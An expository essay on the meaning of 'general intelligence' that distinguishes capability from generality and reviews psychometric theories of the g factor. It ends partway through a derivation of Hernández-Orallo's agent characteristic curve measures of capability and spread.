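# Generality and capability: two properties behind the term "general intelligence"

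## What people mean by "general intelligence"

Psychologists introduced the term "general intelligence" early in the twentieth century, and AI researchers took it up much later. In both fields it roughly means the ability to do well at many different kinds of task. The term covers two properties of an agent, which is anything that attempts tasks, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Capability is how hard the tasks are that the agent can do, and generality is how close it comes to succeeding at all the easier tasks. When the two rise together, as they often do, people take evidence of one as evidence of the other.

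Suppose one agent proves very hard theorems but can do nothing else, while another gets every simple task right, whatever the subject, but fails at anything difficult. People who emphasize "intelligence" will say the first has more general intelligence, since the second never does anything impressive, while people who emphasize "general" will choose the second. Both groups are using the term correctly, and watching the agents for longer wouldn't settle the disagreement, because everyone already agrees about what each agent can do. A real dispute of this kind arose in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in a language model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

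### Terms for comparing agents

Task difficulty is a number that a tester assigns to a task. It is intrinsic if it is based on the task's own features, such as the size of a maze, and extrinsic if it is based on how other agents perform on the task. Capability is how high on this scale an agent can succeed. Generality is how completely the agent's successes cover the tasks up to a given difficulty. Breadth is the number of different kinds of task it can do at a stated level.

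Nobody observes capability or generality directly. Psychologists call such a property a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute that testers postulate and assume test performance reflects. AI evaluators need to state this assumption but often don't. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, argues that they treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for the test.

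Suppose a test has four kinds of task, each at four levels of difficulty, which makes sixteen tasks. The specialist and the assistant might perform as follows.

| Kind of task | Specialist solves | Assistant solves |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 | level 1 |
| Routes | nothing | level 1 |
| Letters | nothing | level 1 |
| Schedules | nothing | level 1 |
| Total | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

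The agents have the same average score but behave very differently. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that a rule based only on the mean gives the same score to agents that behave differently, and cannot predict how they will do when the mix of difficulties changes. In this example, the assistant would score 100% on a new test of only level-1 tasks and 0% on one of only level-4 tasks, while the specialist would score 25% on both.

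The table also shows that "how far" in the definition of capability can be measured in more than one way. Judged by the hardest task solved, the specialist reaches level 4 and the assistant level 1. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021), the main attempt to measure the two properties separately, instead takes the success rate over all the tasks at each level and adds up the rates. The specialist then scores a quarter on each of four levels and the assistant scores 1 on a single level, so their capability is equal and they differ only in generality.

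### Four uses of "general"

People often use "general" to mean that an agent can do many kinds of task today. This is breadth, and current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) tend to pair it with a standard of performance. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), for example, names "versatility" and "proficiency". Which of the two imaginary agents has more breadth depends on the level. At level 1, the assistant can do four kinds of task and the specialist can do one. At level 4, the specialist can still do one, but the assistant can do none.

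Succeeding evenly across tasks is different from succeeding at many of them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call an agent fully general only if it covers all tasks up to some common level of difficulty, however low or high that level is. The assistant qualifies, at level 1. An agent that did a hundred kinds of task superbly but failed at the easiest version of fifty others would have far more breadth than the assistant but less generality. The two ideas are easy to confuse, even in careful work. Dhar and colleagues, who want to replace the vaguer "intelligence" with generality, first define it as average performance across all tasks and a little later as a quantity that is high when success is concentrated on easy tasks. The specialist and the assistant tie under the first definition, but the assistant is more general under the second.

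In psychology the word has a third meaning. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, rather than just the number of abilities. Two tests correlate positively when people who do better on one tend to do better on the other. The g factor is a statistical summary of such correlations, so it describes a population. If the better spellers in a class are also the better adders, the correlation between the two skills may be strong even if nobody in the class can do long division, read a map or do much else. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares this to athletic tests, whose scores would also correlate and could yield a "physical g factor" that matched the everyday idea of fitness. A fit person still can't do everything a body could do, such as fly.

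A correlation also doesn't guarantee anything about one individual. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, the paper that started this line of research, found that musical ability went along with school marks, but noted in a footnote that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually". Spearman saw no contradiction, because a correlation is a measured tendency and allows for exceptions. A psychologist therefore couldn't say whether the specialist or the assistant is more general in this third sense without reference to a population.

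The remaining use concerns learning. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, recommends judging generality by how much something learns rather than how much it knows. In the page's example, Alice, new in town, memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice might well do better on a test of her usual routes, since she doesn't need to stop to plan, but Beth does better when both have to find an unfamiliar address. Chollet similarly defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system turns its experience and built-in knowledge into new skills.

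Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this the *potential* view of general intelligence and contrast it with *actual* performance on skills an agent already has. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that no mature formal theory of generality exists. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a formula, but it measures evenness. They think it could extend to learning, but every experiment in their paper tests skills the agents already had. The table above doesn't measure learning either, so one agent might learn faster than the other, or neither might be able to learn at all.

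The jingle fallacy is psychologists' term for the mistake of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Anxiety researchers made this mistake for years by using "anxiety" for both trait anxiety and trait fear, which correlate only modestly.

### Where the term came from

The phrase "general intelligence" is confusing partly because it has two sources. The first is the work of the psychologist Charles Spearman, who compared schoolchildren's marks and reputations for cleverness with their ability to tell apart nearly identical tones, shades and weights. The measures were correlated, and he inferred a common function behind them. "General Intelligence" entered psychology as the provisional name he proposed for this supposed cause of the correlation.

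AI researchers took up the word "generality" to describe something their programs lacked. John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, gave his 1971 Turing Award lecture on the subject, could not write it up to his satisfaction, and tried again in 1986. In the resulting paper, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the lack of generality had been obvious in 1958 and still was. A small addition to the idea behind a program often forced a complete rewrite, and no one knew how to build a store of common-sense knowledge that any program could use. For example, the medical program MYCIN had many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing an illness but could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body. McCarthy gave more credit to the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and colleagues proposed in 1957, because it separated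 the method of pursuing goals from the subject matter. He thought it failed as a *general* solver because most problems do not fit the form it required, which was to turn one expression into another by permitted rules. For McCarthy, generality is how well methods and stored knowledge carry over to problems their designers did not have in mind. This meaning is close to the learning sense and does not involve correlations.

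The term "artificial general intelligence" came later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a book title because they thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. They asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg proposed the phrase. Some years later they learned that Mark Gubrud had already used it in a 1997 paper on military technology, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud's definition combines level and breadth. It describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can also replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. Goertzel liked the new term's echo of the g factor, but he thought "general" was problematic because every real system is better at some problems than at others. He had separately published a formal definition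 of "generality of intelligence" that kept it distinct from "degree of intelligence", so the distinction was available early on. By Krakauer's account, the later argument over general intelligence in AI made little reference to the research on human tests.

### How one score comes to stand for two properties

Treating capability and generality as one property would do little harm if they always went together. They usually do, at least in people, so results about one can be confounded by the other. *Confound* (2019), a Lancaster University glossary entry, defines a confounded result as one with two or more explanations, usually because the study could not control some other variable.

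Suppose a teacher gives the sixteen tasks from the table to a class. Weak pupils solve only two or three of the level-1 tasks. Average pupils solve all of level 1 and some of level 2. Strong pupils solve everything up to level 3 and score 12. In this class, pupils who reach higher levels also leave fewer gaps, so the total rises with both properties and the teacher can infer either one from it. She concludes, correctly for this class, that anyone who scores 12 can solve any level-1 task.

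Then a newcomer scores 12 by solving the proofs, routes and letters at all four levels but none of the schedules. The teacher's rule predicts that the newcomer will solve the easiest schedule, but the newcomer fails it. The teacher could have foreseen this from a list of the tasks the newcomer had solved, but not from testing another hundred pupils of the usual kind, because their reach and coverage would have kept rising together.

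Among people, skill at chess is decent evidence of many other abilities. Someone who plays at championship level can also learn checkers and go to the shop for milk. As *If Anyone Builds It* notes, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not do these other things. It could not play any board game except chess. People had learned to infer other abilities from chess skill by observing other people, so the inference was sound for humans but did not hold for Deep Blue.

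People are more likely to mistake generality for capability than the reverse. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that the savant is a familiar example of a capable specialist, whereas a general system that is not very intelligent is hard to picture. Familiarity with savants reminds people that a system can be brilliant at one thing without being general. They have no similar reminder that a system can be general without being very capable, so they may credit one that handles many kinds of requests with more capability than it has. In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could already point to a rough example in large language models, which they described as "reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks".

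The same paper argues that a weak generalist, such as a species that can handle two undemanding situations, is more likely to thrive than a species that can handle only one demanding situation, provided that all three situations are equally common and equally rewarding.

Ordinary testing makes such an agent hard to identify. Testers usually drop the items that everyone passes, because those items don't distinguish one person from another. If the sixteen-task test kept only levels 3 and 4, the specialist would score 2 out of 8 and the assistant would score 0, the same as an agent that could do nothing.

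## Human test batteries and the g factor

Psychologists study general intelligence in people with test batteries, which are sets of different mental tests given to the same people. When many people take a varied battery, every test correlates positively with every other, a finding called the positive manifold. For example, people with above-average vocabulary scores also tend to be above average at mental rotation (picturing how an object looks from another side). Hundreds of studies have found the positive manifold since Spearman's in 1904. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology, although they reject its best-known explanation, that people have a general mental ability.

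### How factor analysis extracts g

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is 1 if the scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and around 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other. The table gives the correlations between four of Spearman's six measures. "Pitch" is the ability to tell similar tones apart.

| | Classics | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
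| Classics | 1 | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 1 | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 1 |
| g loading | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Factor analysis is a method of accounting for a table like this with fewer numbers. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that each score has two parts:

score = (loading × g) + a part specific to that test

The quantity g varies from person to person, and a test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, any two tests correlate only because of g, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. The analyst therefore looks for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. For classics and English, the product is 0.96 × 0.80 = 0.77, and the observed correlation is 0.78. For mathematics and pitch, the product is 0.50, and the observed correlation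 is 0.45.

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for. Variance measures how much people's scores differ. In Spearman's data, g accounts for 92% of the variance in classics and 45% in pitch. The average across the four measures is 64%, which is unusually high. Kovacs and Conway put the usual figure at 40% to 50% when large samples take diverse batteries, so g does not account for at least half of the variance.

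Spearman's model turned out to be wrong in its original form. If g is the only link between tests, the classics–mathematics correlation times the English–pitch correlation must equal the classics–pitch correlation times the English–mathematics correlation, because each product contains all four loadings. In the table the two products are 0.38 and 0.42, which is fairly close, but in larger batteries the mismatches were too big to ignore. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g can explain. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several unrelated "primary mental abilities", but these turned out to correlate with each other as well. Most later models keep both ideas by grouping similar tests under broader abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability, and using g to account for the correlations between those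 abilities.

If all the correlations in a table are positive, it is always possible to extract a general factor in this looser sense, one that correlates positively with every test. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a theorem, not a discovery about the mind. The theorem applies to any group of test-takers, including AI models, whose benchmark scores also yield a general factor. Why the correlations are positive still needs explaining.

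### The case for a real general ability

Scores on different mental tests correlate positively in sample after sample, though mathematically they don't have to. Verbal and spatial scores might correlate negatively, for example, if time spent on words usually came at the expense of time spent on shapes. The simplest explanation for the positive correlations is that all the tests measure the same thing.

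Johnson and colleagues argued in 2004 that g does not depend on the particular tests in a battery, because the g factors from three different batteries were almost identical. Kovacs and Conway accept that g factors from different batteries are statistically close to equivalent, provided that each battery is diverse enough. Deary, Cox and Ritchie (2016), in *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway, report a similar result from the Lothian Birth Cohort 1936, a group of people born that year. They used five tests, including verbal fluency and reaction time, to estimate g. They used four other tests to estimate fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge. The two scores correlated at 0.98.

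*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares mental tests, as defenders of g see them, to a set of mediocre thermometers. No single thermometer is reliable, but a factor analysis of all their readings would recover the temperature, which is real and causes the readings.

Proponents of g can also point to its practical value. Van der Maas and colleagues, who favor another explanation of the correlations, note that researchers use g, whatever it may be, to predict success at school and work. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) add health behavior and mortality to the outcomes it predicts, and conclude that g is obviously important, "whatever it is". Lubinski (2025) considers the measurement of human abilities the most pragmatically effective field in the behavioral sciences, and also the most maligned.

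Researchers disagree about how well IQ predicts job performance. According to the blog post *Strong decrease in predictive validity of IQ tests for work performance* (Progress Focused, 2024), older research by Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation at 0.51 to 0.65, while newer work by Steel and Fariborzi suggests it may be as low as 0.16. IQ would then explain less than 3% of the variance in performance, rather than 26% to 42%. Part of the gap comes from a statistical correction. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. This lowers the correlation, so researchers adjust it upward. Earlier researchers often based the adjustment on the spread of scores in the whole country, which is wider than the spread among applicants, so they adjusted too far.

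Even a high correlation with job performance would not show that g is a single ability. Most jobs call on many skills, so a total over many separate skills would predict performance too. Agreement between batteries is also ambiguous, because if each battery covers a wide range of skills, the peculiarities of individual skills mostly cancel out in the total. The totals will then rank people in nearly the same order whether or not the skills have a common cause.

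Some defenders of g don't think it is an ability. Arthur Jensen, one of the best known, wrote that g is not a mental process like memory or perception. He suspected it reflected the speed of mental operations, which would affect every ability. Deary and colleagues explain a related idea from the psychologist Mike Anderson by analogy with a cassette player. A poor player makes every tape sound bad, though even a good one can't fix a bad recording. One possible counterpart to the player's quality is the health of the brain's white matter, which connects its regions. White matter health alone accounts for about 10% of the variance in g, and adding other brain measures raises this to about 20%, at least in older people. This is evidence of a shared biological influence, but it leaves most of g unexplained.

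### Positive correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's longest-standing opponent, used dice throws in 1916 to show that a general factor can appear in scores that have no single common cause. He later developed the idea into the sampling theory, which holds that the mind contains a very large number of small independent elements, or "bonds", that each test draws on some of them, and that two tests correlate because they share bonds.

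Suppose there are 100 bonds, and a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. A vocabulary test uses 60 of them at random and a rotation test uses 50. On average 30 bonds will belong to both tests, and if all bonds matter equally, the correlation will be

30 / √(60 × 50) = 0.55

This is also √0.6 × √0.5, the product of two loadings, so a factor analyst would find a g that accounts for 60% of the variance in vocabulary and 50% in rotation. These percentages equal the fractions of the bonds that each test uses. Thomson pointed out this equivalence himself. Mathematicians have since proved that no statistical test can distinguish the two theories, and Deary and colleagues agree that the biological evidence can't yet distinguish them either.

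Defenders of g reply that sampling theory may be Spearman's theory in other words. Cyril Burt, a contemporary of Spearman and Thomson, compared the dispute to asking whether a bushel of wheat is one thing or a great many grains. In *A gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) likewise thinks that Thomson restated Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson did not claim that bonds describe how the mind physically works. Thomson ended his 1947 obituary of Spearman by writing "Probably there is a general factor of intelligence".

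Sampling theory also faces empirical objections. Some very narrow tests load heavily on g, although they ought to use few bonds. Repeating digits forward and backward seem closely related but correlate only modestly. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others, which is odd if tests draw at random on the whole brain. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure that all of these findings are robust, and they think some sampling is inevitable because nobody can build a test that uses only one process.

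Mutualism, which van der Maas and others proposed in 2006, traces the correlations to childhood. In this model abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. Better language makes it easier to reason, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to learn language. The mathematics comes from ecology, where similar equations describe species that benefit from each other's presence:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

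The level of ability i is xᵢ. Its growth rate is aᵢ, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, which depends on the person's genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The left side is the speed of growth. The first term on the right describes the ability growing toward its own limit, and the second adds the help from the others. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

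If language and reasoning help each other with M = 0.2 in both directions, a child whose limits are both 10 ends up with 12.5 in each. A second child, with a language limit of 20 and the same reasoning limit of 10, ends up with 22.9 in language and 14.6 in reasoning. The second child reasons better only because of better language. Across many children with unrelated and equally variable limits, the two abilities will correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or 0.38, even though the model includes no general ability. When many abilities all help one another equally, mutualism and a one-factor model with equal loadings produce exactly the same pattern of correlations.

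Mutualism also explains why genes influence g more with age and why adult intelligence is hard to predict from early childhood. Gilles Gignac objected that g is stable from about age three, whereas mutualism should make the correlations grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan answered that his main premise was wrong. Kovacs and Conway doubt that the helping effects are strong enough, because practice in one area usually does little for distant areas. Van der Maas and colleagues say that weak and sparse effects are enough, and that some can even be negative.

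Kovacs and Conway's own account, process overlap theory, is a modern theory similar to Thomson's. They think the processes that tests share are mainly executive ones, such as keeping a goal in mind and holding back an obvious but wrong response. One of their examples is a number series that starts 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the possible answers. Most people immediately think of 16 and have to suppress it to see that the gaps could grow by two, which gives 14. Verbal and visual puzzles require the same kind of suppression.

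The theory differs from Thomson's in how the processes combine. In Thomson's version they add up, so strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Kovacs and Conway allow this within a domain but multiply across domains:

chance of solving an item = chance of meeting its executive demands × chance of meeting its spatial demands

Suppose one person has a 90% chance of meeting the spatial demands of a test item and another has a 60% chance. If both have a 90% chance of meeting the executive demands, they solve 81% and 54% of the items, a gap of 27 points. If both have only a 30% chance, they solve 27% and 18%, a gap of 9 points. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck that makes differences in other abilities harder to see in the scores.

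Experiments by John Duncan are consistent with this account. Participants read letters aloud from one of two streams on a screen, and a sign then indicated whether to switch streams or stay with the same one. Some participants ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly before and after the task. Almost everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 did this, and almost nobody above 100 did.

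On this view, g is an index, much like an economic index that summarizes the state of many businesses without causing their success. Kovacs and Conway (2019) likewise interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities.

Deary and colleagues are unconvinced and call the executive processes "skyhooks", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explanations with nothing underneath to hold them up. Tests of executive function look much like the tests that produce g and correlate very highly with it, so naming executive processes as the cause may only give g another name. The critics also tested a prediction of the theory on 681 members of the Lothian cohort, at an average age of nearly 73. If executive processes are the bottleneck and depend on the front of the brain, tests should correlate more strongly in people whose frontal lobes have shrunk more. The common factor accounted for an estimated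 52.7% of the variance where shrinkage was greatest and 29.1% where it was least. This difference was in the predicted direction, but the estimates were too uncertain for it to be statistically significant.

Kovacs and Conway argued that only fluid intelligence has a consistent location in the brain. In a second test, however, Deary and colleagues found that g and fluid intelligence had nearly identical relationships to brain structure. This test is less informative than it looks, because two scores that correlate at 0.98 are almost the same and could hardly have different relationships to anything else.

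### A population's g and one person's generality

Whichever explanation is right, g describes a population, not how evenly one person performs. Suppose three people take two tests, each scored out of 20 points.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 11 |
| Ben | 2 | 12 |
| Cara | 3 | 13 |

The correlation between the two tests is 1, because whoever does better on one does better on the other by the same amount. A single factor therefore accounts for all the variance. But all three people do far better on test B. If the tests are equally hard, all three specialize in what test B measures.

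A real general cause could produce these scores. Perhaps Cara's brain is faster than Ben's, Ben's is faster than Ann's, and each step up in speed adds one point on any test. Then g would be what Spearman hoped, a common cause of performance on everything, but all three people would still be bad at test A.

Normal scoring hides the problem. Testers usually report how far a score is from the population's average in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance from that average. Ann then scores −1 on both tests, Ben 0 on both, and Cara 1 on both, so each of them appears perfectly even.

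In the opposite case, a thousand people all solve every task up to the same level of difficulty, whatever the subject, and fail everything harder. Their scores on each task are identical, so there are no correlations between tasks and no g. Yet each person is fully general in Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' sense. Kovacs and Conway make a similar point about the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities and limitations but would not have g.

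Test A may be harder, in which case Ann, Ben and Cara could be equally good at both subjects and the ten-point gap would come from the questions. The tester can't tell from the scores alone. Defining difficulty by how many of these same three people fail a question doesn't help, because test A then counts as harder by definition, and a weakness that all three share can never show up. The tester needs either an intrinsic difficulty scale or an extrinsic one based on a different population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues raise the same objection to measuring generality by the variance of one agent's scores, because a score of 0.75 on one task isn't necessarily comparable to 0.75 on another.

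Kovacs and Conway give another example of how an ability can be essential and still not show up in g. Imagine a test of visual puzzles that require telling red, green and yellow apart. In a population with normal color vision, color vision would explain almost none of the variation in scores, because everybody sees the colors well enough. If completely color-blind people take the same test, with the contrast between the colors equalized, even those who work out the rule that doesn't involve color have to guess between three answers. The test requires the same processes in both populations, and only the differences between people have changed.

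This distinction has a philosophical basis, which comes partly from Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003). A latent variable is a quantity, like g, that researchers infer from scores. Borsboom and colleagues argued that anyone who treats a latent variable as the cause of scores has to believe that it exists. They also argued that a model of differences between people supports causal conclusions only about those differences. To explain what happens inside any one person, researchers need a model of that person's own mental processes.

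Kovacs and Conway distinguish two statements about a man called John. The first is that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably do better than most on mental rotation. The positive manifold supports this. The second is that John used his general intelligence to answer both tests. He may have, but the correlations would be the same if he had used different abilities that are correlated in the population. Van der Maas and colleagues give a similar example from chess. The amount of training may explain much of why some players are better than others, but it explains almost nothing about how a player chooses a move.

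Jensen accepted this distinction, writing that a process could be discovered by observing one person, but a factor only by observing a number of people. Defenders of g can therefore agree that it doesn't measure how general an individual's abilities are. A large g in a population is not evidence that the people in it have no gaps in their abilities.

### The law of diminishing returns

In 1927 Spearman proposed that scores on different tests correlate more weakly among more able people, which would mean that g accounts for less of the variance in their scores. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns.

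The classical way to test it is to split a sample into high and low scorers on one test, then analyze the remaining tests in each half. *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports such a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. The researchers split the children three times, using a different test each time, and calculated the first principal component (the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation) separately for high and low scorers.

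| Test that split the children | Variance explained, low scorers | Variance explained, high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning | 43.6% | 36.2% |
| Space relations | 52.9% | 46.2% |
| Numerical ability | 46.2% | 40.9% |

The law held in every comparison, by five to seven percentage points. According to process overlap theory, this happens because weak executive processes limit performance on many different tests, so the scores move together. Differences in specific abilities affect scores more when executive processes are strong. Kovacs and Conway add that g also accounts for less variance in countries with higher average scores, and that it has weakened over the generations as IQ scores have risen.

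*Spearman's law of diminishing returns* (Blum and Holling, 2017), the largest collection of evidence on the law, is a meta-analysis of 408 studies from 106 articles. It found that average correlations and g loadings fall as ability rises, as the law predicts, and that this pattern hardly changed over a century of data. However, *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only a little more than half of the studies directly confirmed the law, and that the effect seems weak overall.

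Results from individual studies are mixed. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10, in samples of about 800 to 4,000. The first component explained more variance in the low-ability half at every age, as the law predicts, but the difference was mostly too small to be statistically significant. An analysis of standardization data from several countries for the Wechsler intelligence tests found no such effect.

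Some of the positive results may come from disturbances that lower test performance rather than from the structure of ability. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated test-takers whose performance suffered to varying degrees from a disturbance such as illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. A child with a fever, for example, does badly on every test, so children like this end up among the low scorers and strengthen the correlations between tests in that group. In the simulation, this was enough to produce diminishing returns.

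Newer studies often avoid splitting the sample. As *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* explains, researchers can add the square of g to the equation for each test score. If the weight on the squared term is negative, each further step up in g raises the score by less than the last, as the law implies. This method uses everyone's scores and doesn't depend on a cutoff between high and low, but it would not by itself remove the effect of a fever.

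Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which holds that g is weaker in abler groups, doesn't imply that able individuals are more specialized. Like a large g, which doesn't make anyone general, it concerns correlations across a group rather than the evenness of one person's scores. Suppose four able people score 18 and 18, 18 and 19, 19 and 18, and 19 and 19 on two equally hard tests. The correlation is zero, so there is no general factor, but nobody's two scores differ by more than a point. Three weaker people score 2 and 12, 5 and 15, and 8 and 18. Their correlation is perfect, but each of them has a gap of ten points. The abler group therefore has a weaker g even though its members' scores are much more even. To find out whether able individuals are more specialized, researchers have to measure evenness in each individual, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues did when they re-tested the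 law.

### Savants and selective brain damage

Savant syndrome is the clearest clinical case of high capability without generality. A savant has a developmental condition or brain injury and one skill far above their general level, sometimes far above almost everyone else's. A well-known example is calendar calculation. The savant can name the day of the week for a date decades away but may struggle with everyday arithmetic or need help to live independently.

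Savants don't contradict the positive manifold, because they are too rare to affect it much. Suppose calendar calculation and reasoning correlate at 0.60 among 999 people, and a savant joins who is four standard deviations above average in calendar calculation and three below in reasoning. The correlation drops only to about 0.58, so a psychologist would have no reason to suspect that the group included anyone unusual.

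Less dramatic separations between abilities are easier to study. Kovacs and Conway cite evidence that damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse. Some developmental disorders have similarly selective effects. If people used a single ability for both kinds of task, it is hard to see how they could lose the ability to do only one kind. A defender of g can answer that the damage affects only specific abilities, which every modern version of the theory includes. That answer is consistent, but the defender must then accept that someone can have a large gap in ability that their g score does not reveal.

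Psychologists once missed such a gap in patients with frontal lobe damage. For decades the standard view was that this damage did not lower IQ. The clinical tests of the time relied heavily on crystallized intelligence, meaning knowledge and skills already acquired, which often survives frontal damage. When researchers separately tested fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, they found it severely impaired. The patients' normal IQ scores accurately summarized their performance on the earlier tests, but those tests contained too few unfamiliar problems to reveal the impairment.

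A savant's calendar calculation ranks as extremely hard if difficulty depends on how many people can do it. On a scale that counts the steps in a task, it is fairly easy, because a short sequence of additions and divisions is enough to find the weekday of any date. A savant's capability therefore depends on which scale the tester chooses, but the gaps in everyday skills are obvious on either one.

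## A measure of generality for a single agent

Gaps in the abilities of savants and frontal-lobe patients are hard to see in g. To find such gaps, a tester needs measures that depend only on one agent's results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose two, capability and generality, and calculate both from a graph of how often the agent succeeds at each level of difficulty. If the tester has an intrinsic difficulty scale, the calculation needs only one agent and as few as five test items, so it also works for AI systems, which don't belong to natural populations.

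### The trouble with variance

Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, explains why the variance of an agent's scores across several tasks fails as a measure of evenness. Suppose one agent scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 on four tasks and another scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent's scores are double the first's, so the pattern is the same, but the variance is four times as large. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean removes this difference, but it doesn't help when each answer is either right or wrong. An agent that gets a proportion p of the answers right then has a variance of p(1 − p), whichever answers they are. The specialist and the assistant each solve a quarter of the sixteen tasks, so both have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.19. An agent that fails every task has zero variance, so it would count as perfectly general.

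Variance can also make the more general agent look like the specialist. In an example from Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, two agents attempt six tasks of four questions each, and both average 0.625. The first scores something on every task and has a variance of 0.016, while the second fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203. The tasks differ in difficulty, and the second agent reliably answers the easy questions but does much worse on harder ones. The first has mixed results at every level of difficulty and misses every question from one of four subject areas. Its task scores don't reveal this gap because the tasks mix questions from different subject areas.

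Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) give a simpler example in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. Nobody would call a calculator general if it could multiply only even numbers. An ordinary pocket calculator also fails at many multiplications, because some numbers are too long for it. People still consider it general for multiplication, since it never fails below a certain difficulty.

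### The agent characteristic curve

An agent characteristic curve plots one agent's success rate against task difficulty. The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of psychological testing that models the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Psychologists usually draw a curve for one question, which rises with the test-taker's ability. An agent characteristic curve keeps the test-taker fixed and varies the difficulty instead, so it normally falls. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014), which calls it an "agent response curve", points out that two agents' curves can cross, so one agent might do worse than another at difficulty 3 but better at difficulty 7.

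The usual models in item response theory give each test-taker one number, ability, which determines where the curve falls. How steeply it falls depends on the questions. These models don't account for someone who fails easy questions and answers hard ones, so psychologists tend to treat such a person as a bad fit to the model. Psychologists have developed many statistics for spotting these people, as Hernández-Orallo (2018) explains in *I.G*. Such a person might be a weak candidate who copied some difficult answers from a neighbor, or a very able one who misread easy questions because they were still learning English. Hernández-Orallo instead treats the pattern as a property of the agent that should have its own number.

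Hernández-Orallo and colleagues work with areas, which don't require the curve to have any particular shape, because real curves are often ragged. When they plotted the results of a simple program for continuing letter series, the curve rose and fell repeatedly and had no meaningful slope.

### Capability, spread and generality

Let h stand for difficulty and ψ(h) for the agent's success rate at difficulty h, from 0 to 1. Capability is the area under the curve:

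Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A success rate has no units, so capability has the same units as difficulty. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a capability of 2.

The agent's capability stays at 2 whether the test consists mostly of easy tasks or mostly of hard ones. Its average score changes with the mix, so a score of 80% may only mean that the questions were trivial. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, considers capability's independence from the mix of tasks a key advantage of measuring it rather than test performance.

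The next step is to find out where on the scale the agent's successes lie. The first moment of the curve weights each success by its difficulty:

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is smallest when the agent's successes are packed as far to the left as possible. No success rate can exceed 100%, so the tightest packing is complete success from difficulty 0 to difficulty Ψ, which gives M = Ψ²/2. Spread measures how far the real curve exceeds this minimum:

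S² = 2 × (M − Ψ²/2) = 2M − Ψ²

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

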